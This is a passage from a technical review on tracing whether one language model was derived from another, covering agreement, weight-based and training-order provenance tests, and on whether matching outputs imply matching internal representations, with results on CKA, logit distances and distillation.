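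With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95%. Recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Recall could not have been much higher, because the true parent was the model most similar to the child in only 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones.

More prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because the test then detected smaller differences in similarity, including some that had nothing to do with descent. The 5% threshold limits errors caused by an unlucky choice of prompts, but not the chance of wrongly concluding that one model was made from another when they are similar for a different reason.

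The precision figures also depend on how the researchers built the collections. Every child model in the first collection had its parent among the candidates, so the only possible false positive was naming the wrong parent. In the second, some family relationships were inferred from model names, descriptions or similar weights, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

When Nikolić and colleagues tested one suspected parent at a time, precision rose to almost 100%. But they chose the false suspects at random. A real accuser would probably start with a model that already looked similar, which makes a false match more likely.

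The test can use fewer prompts if they are chosen carefully. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt they kept and chose the one that best separated the known models. Average agreement between the smaller pretrained models fell from 33% to 6%, and 500 of these prompts worked about as well as 3,000 ordinary ones.

### Choosing the control models

The controls determine how much agreement counts as unusual. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included specialists in areas such as medicine and programming. Two programming models may agree far more often with each other than with general models, even if neither was made from the other.

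In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a case where the test fails even with all ten controls from the first collection. They measured how often several models matched Pythia-1.4b on passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data.

| Compared with Pythia-1.4b | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First fine-tuned copy | 0.821 |
| Separately trained twin, on the Pile without duplicates | 0.798 |
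| Second fine-tuned copy | 0.771 |
| Most similar of the ten controls | 0.645 |

The twin agreed with Pythia more often than one of Pythia's descendants did. The test would classify the twins as related by descent, with a p-value of about 0.00001, although neither was made from the other.

Using training text as prompts may have raised the twins' agreement. But on prompts written for the test, Nikolić and colleagues found 62% agreement between the twins of a smaller Pythia model, close to the 64% maximum for any two pretrained models in that collection. The best control would be another model trained from scratch with the same recipe, but usually only the developer could supply one.

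### Searching for several ancestors

A model can have more than one ancestor, for example if one company fine-tunes a base model for conversation and another adapts the result for medicine. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors.

Their method first assumes that all candidates are equally similar to the child. If so, shuffling the candidates' scores within each prompt should make no systematic difference. They compare the closest candidate's lead with the leads in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. If the real lead is unusually large, they add that candidate to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate has an unusually large lead.

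They tested the method on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average.

The method is designed to return a set that includes every ancestor with at least 95% probability, given enough prompts. This works only if the ancestors are measurably closer to the child than the unrelated candidates. If heavy fine-tuning has left the child no more similar to an ancestor than to an unrelated model, the set will usually omit that ancestor. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues also found that when there was at most one ancestor, larger pools of candidates made the results worse. They attribute this to unrelated candidates that resemble the true source, such as models from the same family.

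### Identifying a model from its favourite numbers

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify models from the numbers the models choose, without comparing answers to the same prefix. They asked 51 models, including recent GPT, Claude and Gemini versions, to choose 294 integers between 1 and 355 by first instinct, without using tools. The models favour some numbers and patterns, and a classifier learned these habits from 3,525 answers.

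The classifier identified the exact model from one new answer 92.7% of the time and the correct developer 97.6% of the time. With four answers, these figures rose to 97.1% and 100%. The 100% is less certain than it looks because the 5,867 groups of four answers reused the same 756 test answers.

This can help a customer check whether a service runs the model it advertises, but it doesn't test whether one model was made from another. The classifier always assigns an answer to one of the 51 models it was trained on, even if another model wrote it. To show that the method can trace ancestry, researchers would have to test it on fine-tuned copies absent from its training data. Meng and colleagues also didn't separately control system prompts or sampling settings, so changing either might alter the habits.

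### The case of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3

Kim and colleagues found 99.87% agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which is much harder to attribute to ordinary similarity. Both models were wrong on about 22% of 14,042 questions, or roughly 3,100, so they gave different wrong answers on only about four of these.

Tempting wrong options alone can't explain why these two models agree so often, because other pairs would then agree nearly as often. The simplest explanations are that both names led to the same model or to nearly identical copies, or that the leaderboard recorded one model's answers under both names. The agreement rate can't show which model came first, or whether any copying was licensed or unauthorised. Running both models on new questions would test for a recording error, and comparing their weights would show whether they share an origin.

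### Tests based on weights

A network's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each computing one number. Before training, the units have random weights and their order is arbitrary. Fine-tuning normally keeps that order.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random weights. They match each unit in one model to a similar unit in the other, then check whether matched units tend to occupy the same positions. If the models started separately, the positions should be unrelated, even if both models learned from identical data. The test gives an exact p-value.

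One test was run on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training. The test also gave no false positive for two OLMo models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

Comparing predictions did not reliably show which of the same pairs were related. Llama 2's predictions had a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama, which started from different random weights.

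Someone could hide a copy from this test by reordering its hidden units, which doesn't change any output. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after reordering and works across architectures, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can trace individual layers, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably used to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

### Tests based on the order of training data

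Kuditipudi and colleagues don't need the suspected child's weights, but they need to know the order of the parent's training data. A language model tends to retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so they test whether the suspected child assigns higher probabilities to passages that came later in the parent's training.

If the parent's developer shuffled the data, an independently trained model should not systematically favour the later passages, even if it was trained on the same text. The test therefore avoids the false alarm with the Pythia twins.

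The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also strongly suggested that a widely used Pythia model, publicly documented as trained on data without duplicates, had apparently been trained on the version with duplicates.

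The correlations with training order are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for Pythia's descendants and 5 million for OLMo's. Few companies publish their training order, though a developer could disclose it for part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

### Distillation, siblings and heavy training

Whether a distilled model (the student) counts as "made from" its teacher depends on how the test defines independence. Zhu and colleagues count a student that starts from random weights as independent, because it has copied no weights from the teacher. Under the definition used by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the same student isn't independent, because it learned from answers that depend on the teacher's training run, though the traces may be too faint to detect.

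Distillation can also mislead an agreement test, because two models distilled from the same teacher may agree unusually often even though neither was made from the other. Researchers could detect this by including the teacher among the candidate sources, but only if they know which model it was.

Siblings cause a similar problem. If two companies fine-tune the same open model and that model isn't among the candidates, each company's version may look like the parent of the other. The weight-based test also can't distinguish siblings from parent and child, but release dates and records of who had access to the weights can help.

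A negative result doesn't prove independence either. Heavy further training can remove the extra agreement, as the comparison of Llama 2 with CodeLlama suggests. A company that knows about the test could also deliberately alter its model's outputs, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't design their test to withstand this.

Common ancestry is also different from having similar representations now. A model's ancestry depends on where its weights came from, which stays the same even if further training changes its internal vectors. And two models with separate starting weights may learn similar representations from the same data.

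## Does identical output imply identical computation or representation?

Two models can produce the same output on every input and still compute it by different steps. But if two language models give every token the same probability after every prefix, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations are linearly equivalent, meaning an invertible linear map turns one into the other. This isn't guaranteed for models whose probabilities are only close, and a high agreement rate doesn't even show that the probabilities are close.

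### Five meanings of "the same"

People who call two models the same may be making any of five claims, which the following table lists roughly from weakest to strongest. If two models make the same predictions on all inputs, the two claims above that one in the table are also true. But two models with the same representations are guaranteed to make the same predictions only if their readouts also match.

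| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Same predictions on a sample | Running both models on that sample |
| Same predictions on a distribution of inputs | No finite test, though a random sample limits how often they can differ |
| Same predictions on all inputs | A proof, usually from the weights |
| Same representations | A comparison of internal vectors, or a theorem that derives them from the outputs |
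| Same algorithm | Evidence about the intermediate steps, for example from altering them and recording the effect |

Models can share last-layer representations without sharing an algorithm. Suppose two networks check whether a number is divisible by 9, one by adding its digits and the other by long division, and both store the result as a single number in their last layer. Their answers and last-layer representations match on every input.

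An agreement rate directly establishes only how often two models match on the sample. If the sample is random, it also supports an upper bound on how often they disagree across the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose two models give the same top token on all 10,000 randomly drawn prefixes. If they disagree on a share $d$ of prefixes in the distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample is $(1-d)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $d$ is about 0.0003, so with 95% confidence the models disagree on at most about 0.03% of prefixes from that distribution. For a sample of $n$ prefixes with no disagreements, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

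A disagreement rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 different predictions in every billion. The calculation also assumes independent draws. If the 10,000 prefixes come from 100 documents, and the models either match throughout a document or differ throughout it, the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent draws and the limit rises to about 3%.

The limit doesn't apply to other text. Two models could match on English news but differ on every prefix in Basque, or on every prefix that contains a certain password. A simplified copy of a model can fail on new data in the same way. A larger sample can't cover all inputs either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ prefixes of ten tokens.

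### When equal probabilities determine the representation

If the outputs did match everywhere, a theorem would connect them to the final layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a version of it that builds on work by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) and others. It covers models of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}.$$

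Here $f(x)$, the embedding, is the vector the encoder produces for prefix $x$, and $g(y)$, the unembedding, is the readout's row of weights for token $y$. This is the two-stage form from the first section, but with no constants added to the scores.

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\left(g(y)-g(y_0)\right).$$

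Each ratio of probabilities therefore gives a linear equation for the internal vector. Model A in the first section gave *mat* a probability of 0.5, *floor* 0.3 and *sofa* 0.2. With *sofa* as the reference token $y_0$, the log ratios are ln 2.5 = 0.92 for *mat* and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for *floor*. If the internal vector has two numbers, and the unembeddings of *mat* and *floor* minus that of *sofa* are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector must be (0.92, 0.41).

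Suppose another model gives the same probabilities, but its difference for *mat* is (2, 0). Its vector must then be (0.46, 0.41). Halving the first number turns one vector into the other, and the same rule works for every prefix because the unembeddings don't change from prefix to prefix.

For vectors of $M$ numbers, the equations for $M$ tokens give $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, where the columns of $L$ are the first model's unembedding differences and a prime marks the second model. If $L$ has an inverse, then

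$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}.$$

The diversity condition ensures that $L$ and $A$ are both invertible. It requires $M+1$ tokens such that subtracting one token's unembedding from the other $M$ gives linearly independent vectors. It also requires $M+1$ prefixes whose embeddings have the same property. In effect, the model has to use all $M$ dimensions. Language models can easily meet this condition, since they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

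The theorem requires the two encoders' final vectors to have the same number of dimensions, but the encoders can differ in architecture and depth. It also requires the full probabilities. If a researcher knows only each model's most probable token, the equations become inequalities, which show only that one score is higher than the rest. The vector for each prefix could then lie anywhere in the region where that token has the highest score. Two models could therefore have 100% top-1 agreement on all possible inputs without any linear map between their representations.

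### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Separately trained models never match exactly, and nearly equal probabilities don't imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their embeddings stay far from linearly equivalent.

A small version of the construction uses four tokens and two-dimensional vectors. In the first model, the unembeddings of tokens 1 to 4 point east, north, west and south. Each prefix has a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the unembedding of its most probable token. The second model swaps the directions of tokens 3 and 4, and the vectors of prefixes whose most probable token is 3 or 4 change direction to match. Every prefix keeps the same top token, with the same probability.

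No linear map turns the first set of vectors into the second. The vectors that point east are the same in both models, so a linear map would also have to leave the opposite vectors, which point west, unchanged. But the vectors that point west in the first model point south in the second.

The swap does change some probabilities, because the least likely token is always the one opposite the prefix's vector. For a prefix that points east, that token is 3 in the first model and 4 in the second. Lengthening the unembeddings without changing the prefix vectors makes this difference harder to detect, because the top token then has almost all the probability. When the unembeddings have length 3, the top token has a probability of 0.91 and the KL divergence is 0.13 nats. At length 12, the top token has a probability above 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.00007 nats.

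Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models in which more tokens change places. They measured how similar the embeddings were using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations and 0 when there is no linear relation.

| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
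| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Top-1 agreement is 100% in every row, since the construction never changes a prefix's top token.

A small KL divergence is strong evidence that two models' outputs are similar, but it places no useful limit on how different their internal vectors are. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that when the divergence is small enough, no test of the next tokens can reliably tell two models apart. At a divergence of 0.0001 nats, any yes-or-no test of one sampled token would give "yes" for one model at most 0.7 percentage points more often than for the other.

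Since this pair was built by hand, it doesn't show that training produces such models. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

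However, the KL divergence between these classifiers was about 1.1, far from zero. The result shows that equally good models can arrange the same categories differently, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs do so in practice. The classifiers' representations also had only two dimensions, which forces ten categories into a ring where they can easily swap places. A language model's representations have far more dimensions.

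Larger networks may have less of this problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial classification task, with 20 random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units. Among the runs that reached 90% accuracy, wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar representations, and varied less from seed to seed.

### What unlikely tokens reveal

KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the token adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence. But its log probabilities differ by 6.9, which can reflect a large difference between the models' internal vectors.

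Determining a vector of 1,000 numbers from the linear equations takes 1,000 independent log ratios. If only ten tokens have an appreciable probability after some prefix, a small KL divergence closely constrains the nine independent log ratios between them. The vector can still vary widely in the other 991 directions, as long as the remaining tokens stay unlikely.

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proposed the log-likelihood variance distance, which works with log probabilities and can avoid this problem. It rescales each token's log probabilities by how much they vary across prefixes, takes the difference between the two models, and measures how much that difference varies. For the simulated pair, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

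They prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the length of the representation vectors. The measure runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useful only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.0005 for vectors of 1,000 numbers. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply.

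Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A logit is a token's score before softmax. If $u(x)$ lists a model's logits for prefix $x$, shifted so that they average zero, the squared logit distance is the average of

$$\left\|u(x)-u'(x)\right\|^2$$

over prefixes. They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\geq\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{M\mu},$$

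where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. If $M$ is 1,000, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the squared distance is 50, the correlation is at least 0.9.

KL divergence can limit the logit distance too. If neither model ever gives a token a probability below some minimum $\tau$, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\leq\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

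With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum token probability $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000. A KL divergence of 0.0001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300. In the example with $M\mu$ = 500, this gives no information about the correlation. Real models give many tokens much smaller probabilities, so the guarantee is even weaker for them. A similar but weaker limit holds when only one of the two models keeps every token's probability at or above $\tau$.

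### Students that lose their teacher's concepts

This matters for distillation, where developers commonly train the student to minimise its KL divergence from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues compared such students with others trained to minimise the difference in logits. One experiment used artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes, each labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher learned both the classes and the attributes. The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each model's internal vectors.

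| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at naming the class, but a linear classifier could identify the attributes from the student's representations only slightly more often than guessing would (3% of the time). It would therefore have been wrong to assume that the student stored crest colour the same way as the teacher. The student may still encode the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

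The other experiments had smaller effects in the same direction. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, the correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for KL students and about 0.77 for both kinds of logit student. On a simple artificial task where every model was 99.9% accurate, the correlation was 0.58 for KL students and 0.999 for the others.

On the bird pictures and the artificial task, the students trained on logits also ended up with a *lower* KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL students had therefore not matched the teacher's probabilities as well as they could have, and part of the gap may come from how hard each objective is to optimise. Comparing students with equal KL divergence would be a stricter test.

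Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tried this on language models. They also point out that a teacher's logits for very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, and a student that copies them would learn the noise too.

### Earlier layers have more freedom

Everything so far concerns the last vector before the readout. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because later layers transform their vectors nonlinearly before any token gets a score.

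Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the guarantee to earlier layers under an extra assumption. Suppose that two networks have identical outputs, and that the part of each network after some layer changes small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$ in either direction. The two networks' vectors at that layer then match after a rotation, reflection or shift, up to an error proportional to

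$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

This is 0 if the later layers preserve distances exactly, 0.14 if they distort distances by 1%, and 0.46 if by 10%.

Nelson and colleagues say the assumption is hard to test, although several common training techniques bring networks closer to satisfying it. It fails whenever later layers discard information, because different vectors then produce the same output and the distance between them shrinks to zero. This seems to happen in the picture-question models described earlier, whose middle layers often contained evidence that the answers didn't use.

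Without the assumption, networks that compute the same function can have very different hidden layers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every possible solution for a two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, whose hidden vector is $W_1x$. As in the first section, $W_2$ can undo any invertible linear map applied to that vector. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that $W_2$ removes, so two networks with the same output need not have linearly equivalent representations.

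To demonstrate this, they chose weights that made the hidden vectors of a set of items form the outline of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly. They then changed the hidden activations of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. The changed activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, but the predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

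This is consistent with the theorem about final layers. Ten digit classes have too few unembeddings to span 1,024 dimensions, so the diversity condition fails and the readout leaves most directions unused.

Trained networks don't usually have arbitrary representations, and Braun and colleagues asked what might prevent them. In linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights rules out arbitrary representations, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. For example, a network can compute $6x$ as 3 × 2$x$ or as 600 × 0.01$x$. If the weight on $x$ is off by 0.01, the output is off by 0.03$x$ in the first case and by 6$x$ in the second. The solutions that tolerate such errors best have small hidden vectors and small readout weights, and they all arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotations and reflections.

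When Braun and colleagues first trained the digit network from small starting weights, its hidden activations also followed the digit classes. Two trained networks may therefore have similar hidden layers because training favours small weights, rather than because their shared function requires it.

### Similar for which task, and in which direction?

Similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs either. Braun and colleagues point out that two networks with the same hidden vectors can compute different functions because their readouts differ. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. The two claims are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar if a suitable readout could predict the answer equally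 well from either one, regardless of what the existing readouts do.

Under that definition, similar representations imply functional similarity, but not the reverse. Suppose one encoder keeps the number of a sentence's subject and the sentence's tense, and another keeps only the number. Both keep enough information to choose between *is* and *are*, so they are functionally similar for that task. Their representations still differ, because the tense can be recovered only from the first.

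Researchers can use stitching to test whether two networks represent inputs in the same way. They train a small adapter that converts one network's internal vectors into a form that the later layers of the other can use, and then measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. Suppose one encoder keeps everything a second encoder keeps, plus verb tense. An adapter from the first to the second could reproduce everything the second keeps, but an adapter in the other direction couldn't restore the tense. Almudévar and Ortega therefore argue that researchers must stitch in both directions.

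The two directions often gave different results across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. Stitching almost always preserved accuracy when representations were nearly identical, but it also preserved accuracy for many pairs with dissimilar representations.

The similarity also depended on the task. With the same encoders, stitching preserved more accuracy for choosing among 20 broad categories than among 100 narrow ones. By the same logic, agreement on yes-or-no questions is weaker evidence of shared information than agreement on detailed answers.

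The measured similarity also depended on which differences the adapter could remove. It was higher with adapters that could apply any linear map plus a shift than with adapters limited to rotation and scaling. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, closely tracked the results from the rotation-and-scaling adapters. A claim that two models have "the same representation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the allowed transformations. The study included no transformers or language models, and it stitched only networks of the same type.

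How strongly each input token influences the prediction follows from a model's outputs, though researchers often look for it inside the model. The Jacobian measures this influence as the change in output scores when a token's input vector shifts slightly. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* proves that two models with nearly the same next-token distributions must have similar Jacobians if neither model's output changes abruptly with small changes in the input. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with closer logits also agreed more on which tokens matter.

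A transformer's total attention to each token roughly tracks this influence, with a rank correlation of 0.64 in a small Qwen model. Across 67 models, each model's attention to the tokens of a document had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. But the models distributed attention differently among their attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights over the text. The distribution over heads at different depths had a correlation of only 0.37 between models with different architectures, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the documents for the same model.

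The Jacobian describes how a network's outputs change with its inputs, so any two networks that compute the same smooth function have the same Jacobian, even if they use different algorithms.

### Why good models agree without being alike inside

If outputs leave so much freedom inside, it may seem odd that separately trained models agree as much as they do. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on the models' internals at all. For any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ with squared errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, let $\bar E$ be the squared error of a third model that averages their predictions. Then

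$$\text{mean of }(f_1-f_2)^2=4\left(\frac{E_1+E_2}{2}-\bar E\right).$$

The mean squared difference between two models is exactly four times what averaging them would gain.

Models A and B from the first section gave *mat*, *floor* and *sofa* probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Suppose the next word is *mat*, so a perfect prediction would be (1, 0, 0). Model A's squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and model B's is 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62, for an average of 0.50. The averaged prediction, (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), has an error of 0.485. The gain from averaging is 0.50 − 0.485 = 0.015, which is a quarter of the squared difference between the models, 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. The errors would change if the next word were *floor* or *sofa*, but the gain would still be 0.015.

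Two models can therefore disagree substantially only if averaging them would improve accuracy substantially. Eaton and colleagues use this to connect agreement with model size. Two networks of size $n$ placed side by side form a network of size $2n$ that outputs their average. The average can't have a lower error than the best network of size $2n$. If $R(n)$ is the lowest error possible at size $n$, and both networks have reached it, their mean squared difference is at most

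$$4\left(R(n)-R(2n)\right).$$

If doubling the networks' size would reduce the error only from 0.300 to 0.295, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 0.02. This bound doesn't require either network to be accurate, because most of the 0.300 may come from words that nobody could predict. It also doesn't require similar weights or hidden layers, since the networks can be placed side by side whatever each one does internally.

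Empirical scaling laws suggest that the benefit of doubling a network's size shrinks as the network grows, typically in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0.05 and 0.5. The upper limit on disagreement would then fall by 3% to 29% with each doubling. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why larger models are more consistent across training runs, and why separately trained language models agree more than they would if their errors were unrelated.

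The bound fits commercial language models only loosely. It requires both models to be close to the best possible for their size on the test text, and if each falls short by $\epsilon$, the limit rises by $4\epsilon$. Companies train on different text and stop training for practical reasons, so $\epsilon$ could easily be larger than the gain from doubling. The identity, by contrast, holds for any two models on any test set, even if their internal representations have nothing in common.

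## What do experiments find when outputs and internals are compared together?

Two models can agree on every prediction and still differ inside, and experiments on how often this happens in trained models have given mixed results. Among copies of one model, those with more similar internal vectors also tend to make more similar predictions. But common scores of internal similarity can be high even for models that have learned nothing, and two models can reach the same prediction by partly different steps.

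### The convergence hypothesis

Much of this work tests a hypothesis from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks with different training data and objectives, including image and text networks, are converging on one shared statistical model of the world. They expected larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive this convergence. Under their hypothesis, networks that work well would all represent the world in the same way.

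The hypothesis is about representations, but it suggests two predictions about agreement. Pairs of models with more similar representations should agree more often, and strong models should be more alike than weak ones in both their representations and their answers. Researchers have also tested whether two models are more alike on the questions they get right, though the hypothesis doesn't directly predict this.

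### Same answers and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families 800 questions, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main analysis uses the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. For each question, they recorded each model's answer and its internal vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

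They measured internal similarity with CKA. After subtracting each model's average vector, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the first model's vectors for questions $i$ and $j$, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the second model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 when both models arrange the questions in the same way, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

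For each pair of models, they grouped the questions by how the two answered and calculated CKA within each group, averaging over the middle layers. The question counts in the table below are averages over pairs, calculated from the published number of models that solved each question.

| Questions compared | CKA | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 | not published |
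| Different answers | 0.951 | not published |
| Both right | 0.897 | 242 |
| Only one right | 0.935 | 328 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 | 230 |

In 83 of the 91 model pairs, CKA was higher for questions the two models answered differently. It was also higher for hard questions (0.897), which at most four of the 14 models solved, than for easy ones (0.830), which at least ten solved.

CKA compares models across a whole group of questions, so a score of 0.951 means that the two models arranged the questions they disagreed on in similar ways. It doesn't mean that they had similar vectors for a particular question and then answered it differently.

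Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones. But they recorded the vectors before the models wrote out any steps, so for this explanation to hold, a shared method would have to be visible in the vectors before most of the calculation had happened.

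The gap between hard and easy questions was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics. These average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the questions together, so much of the overall gap may come from differences in the mix of subjects between the hard and easy groups. A large division that both models make raises CKA. If the division between mathematics and everything else accounts for 90% of the sum of squares in both $K$ and $L$, CKA will be about 0.9 even when the two models arrange the questions within each subject in unrelated ways.

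Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at a "decision" point, the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. At the same token, CKA was 0.875 for layers before this point and 0.274 for layers after it. They conclude that models read questions in similar ways but produce answers in different ways. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, but do not explain how this fits with the 0.274.

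In another test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would be right, then applied it to a second model. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that such classifiers relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in a very small test and 5.5% in a larger one. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. But a model's vectors may encode that a question is hard without the model using that to choose an answer, so the test provides little evidence about whether models share the information that does determine their answers.

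### High similarity without learning

CKA averaged 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between versions of the same models with random weights. Two models with random weights would almost never predict the same next token, so models can have a high CKA and almost no agreement.

The untrained models did represent the questions similarly. Usama and Chang also measured what share of each question's nearest neighbours two models had in common. It was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Untrained models probably overlap because questions with the same words and format produce similar vectors in almost any network. Training then makes the models less alike as each learns its own way to use the text.

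CKA also depends on how many items the researcher compares. As Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the standard version approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the vectors are long and the items few. For $n$ items and unrelated vectors of $d$ independent random numbers, CKA is roughly

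$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common length in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gives 0.95 for 200 items, 0.84 for 800 and 0.09 for 40,000. Real vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers these figures. The bias can raise every score in the table above, but it doesn't explain their order, because the "both right" and "both wrong" groups are almost the same size.

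Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this bias by repeatedly shuffling one model's items so that they no longer correspond to the other's. They then set the zero of the scale near the top of the shuffled scores, much as kappa sets its zero at chance agreement. If the shuffled scores reach 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33. They apply the same correction when researchers report only the most similar pair of layers, because two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible pairs, and the highest score among them will be partly due to luck.

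After this correction, the apparent convergence between vision and language models largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures. The models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which items are close to each other.

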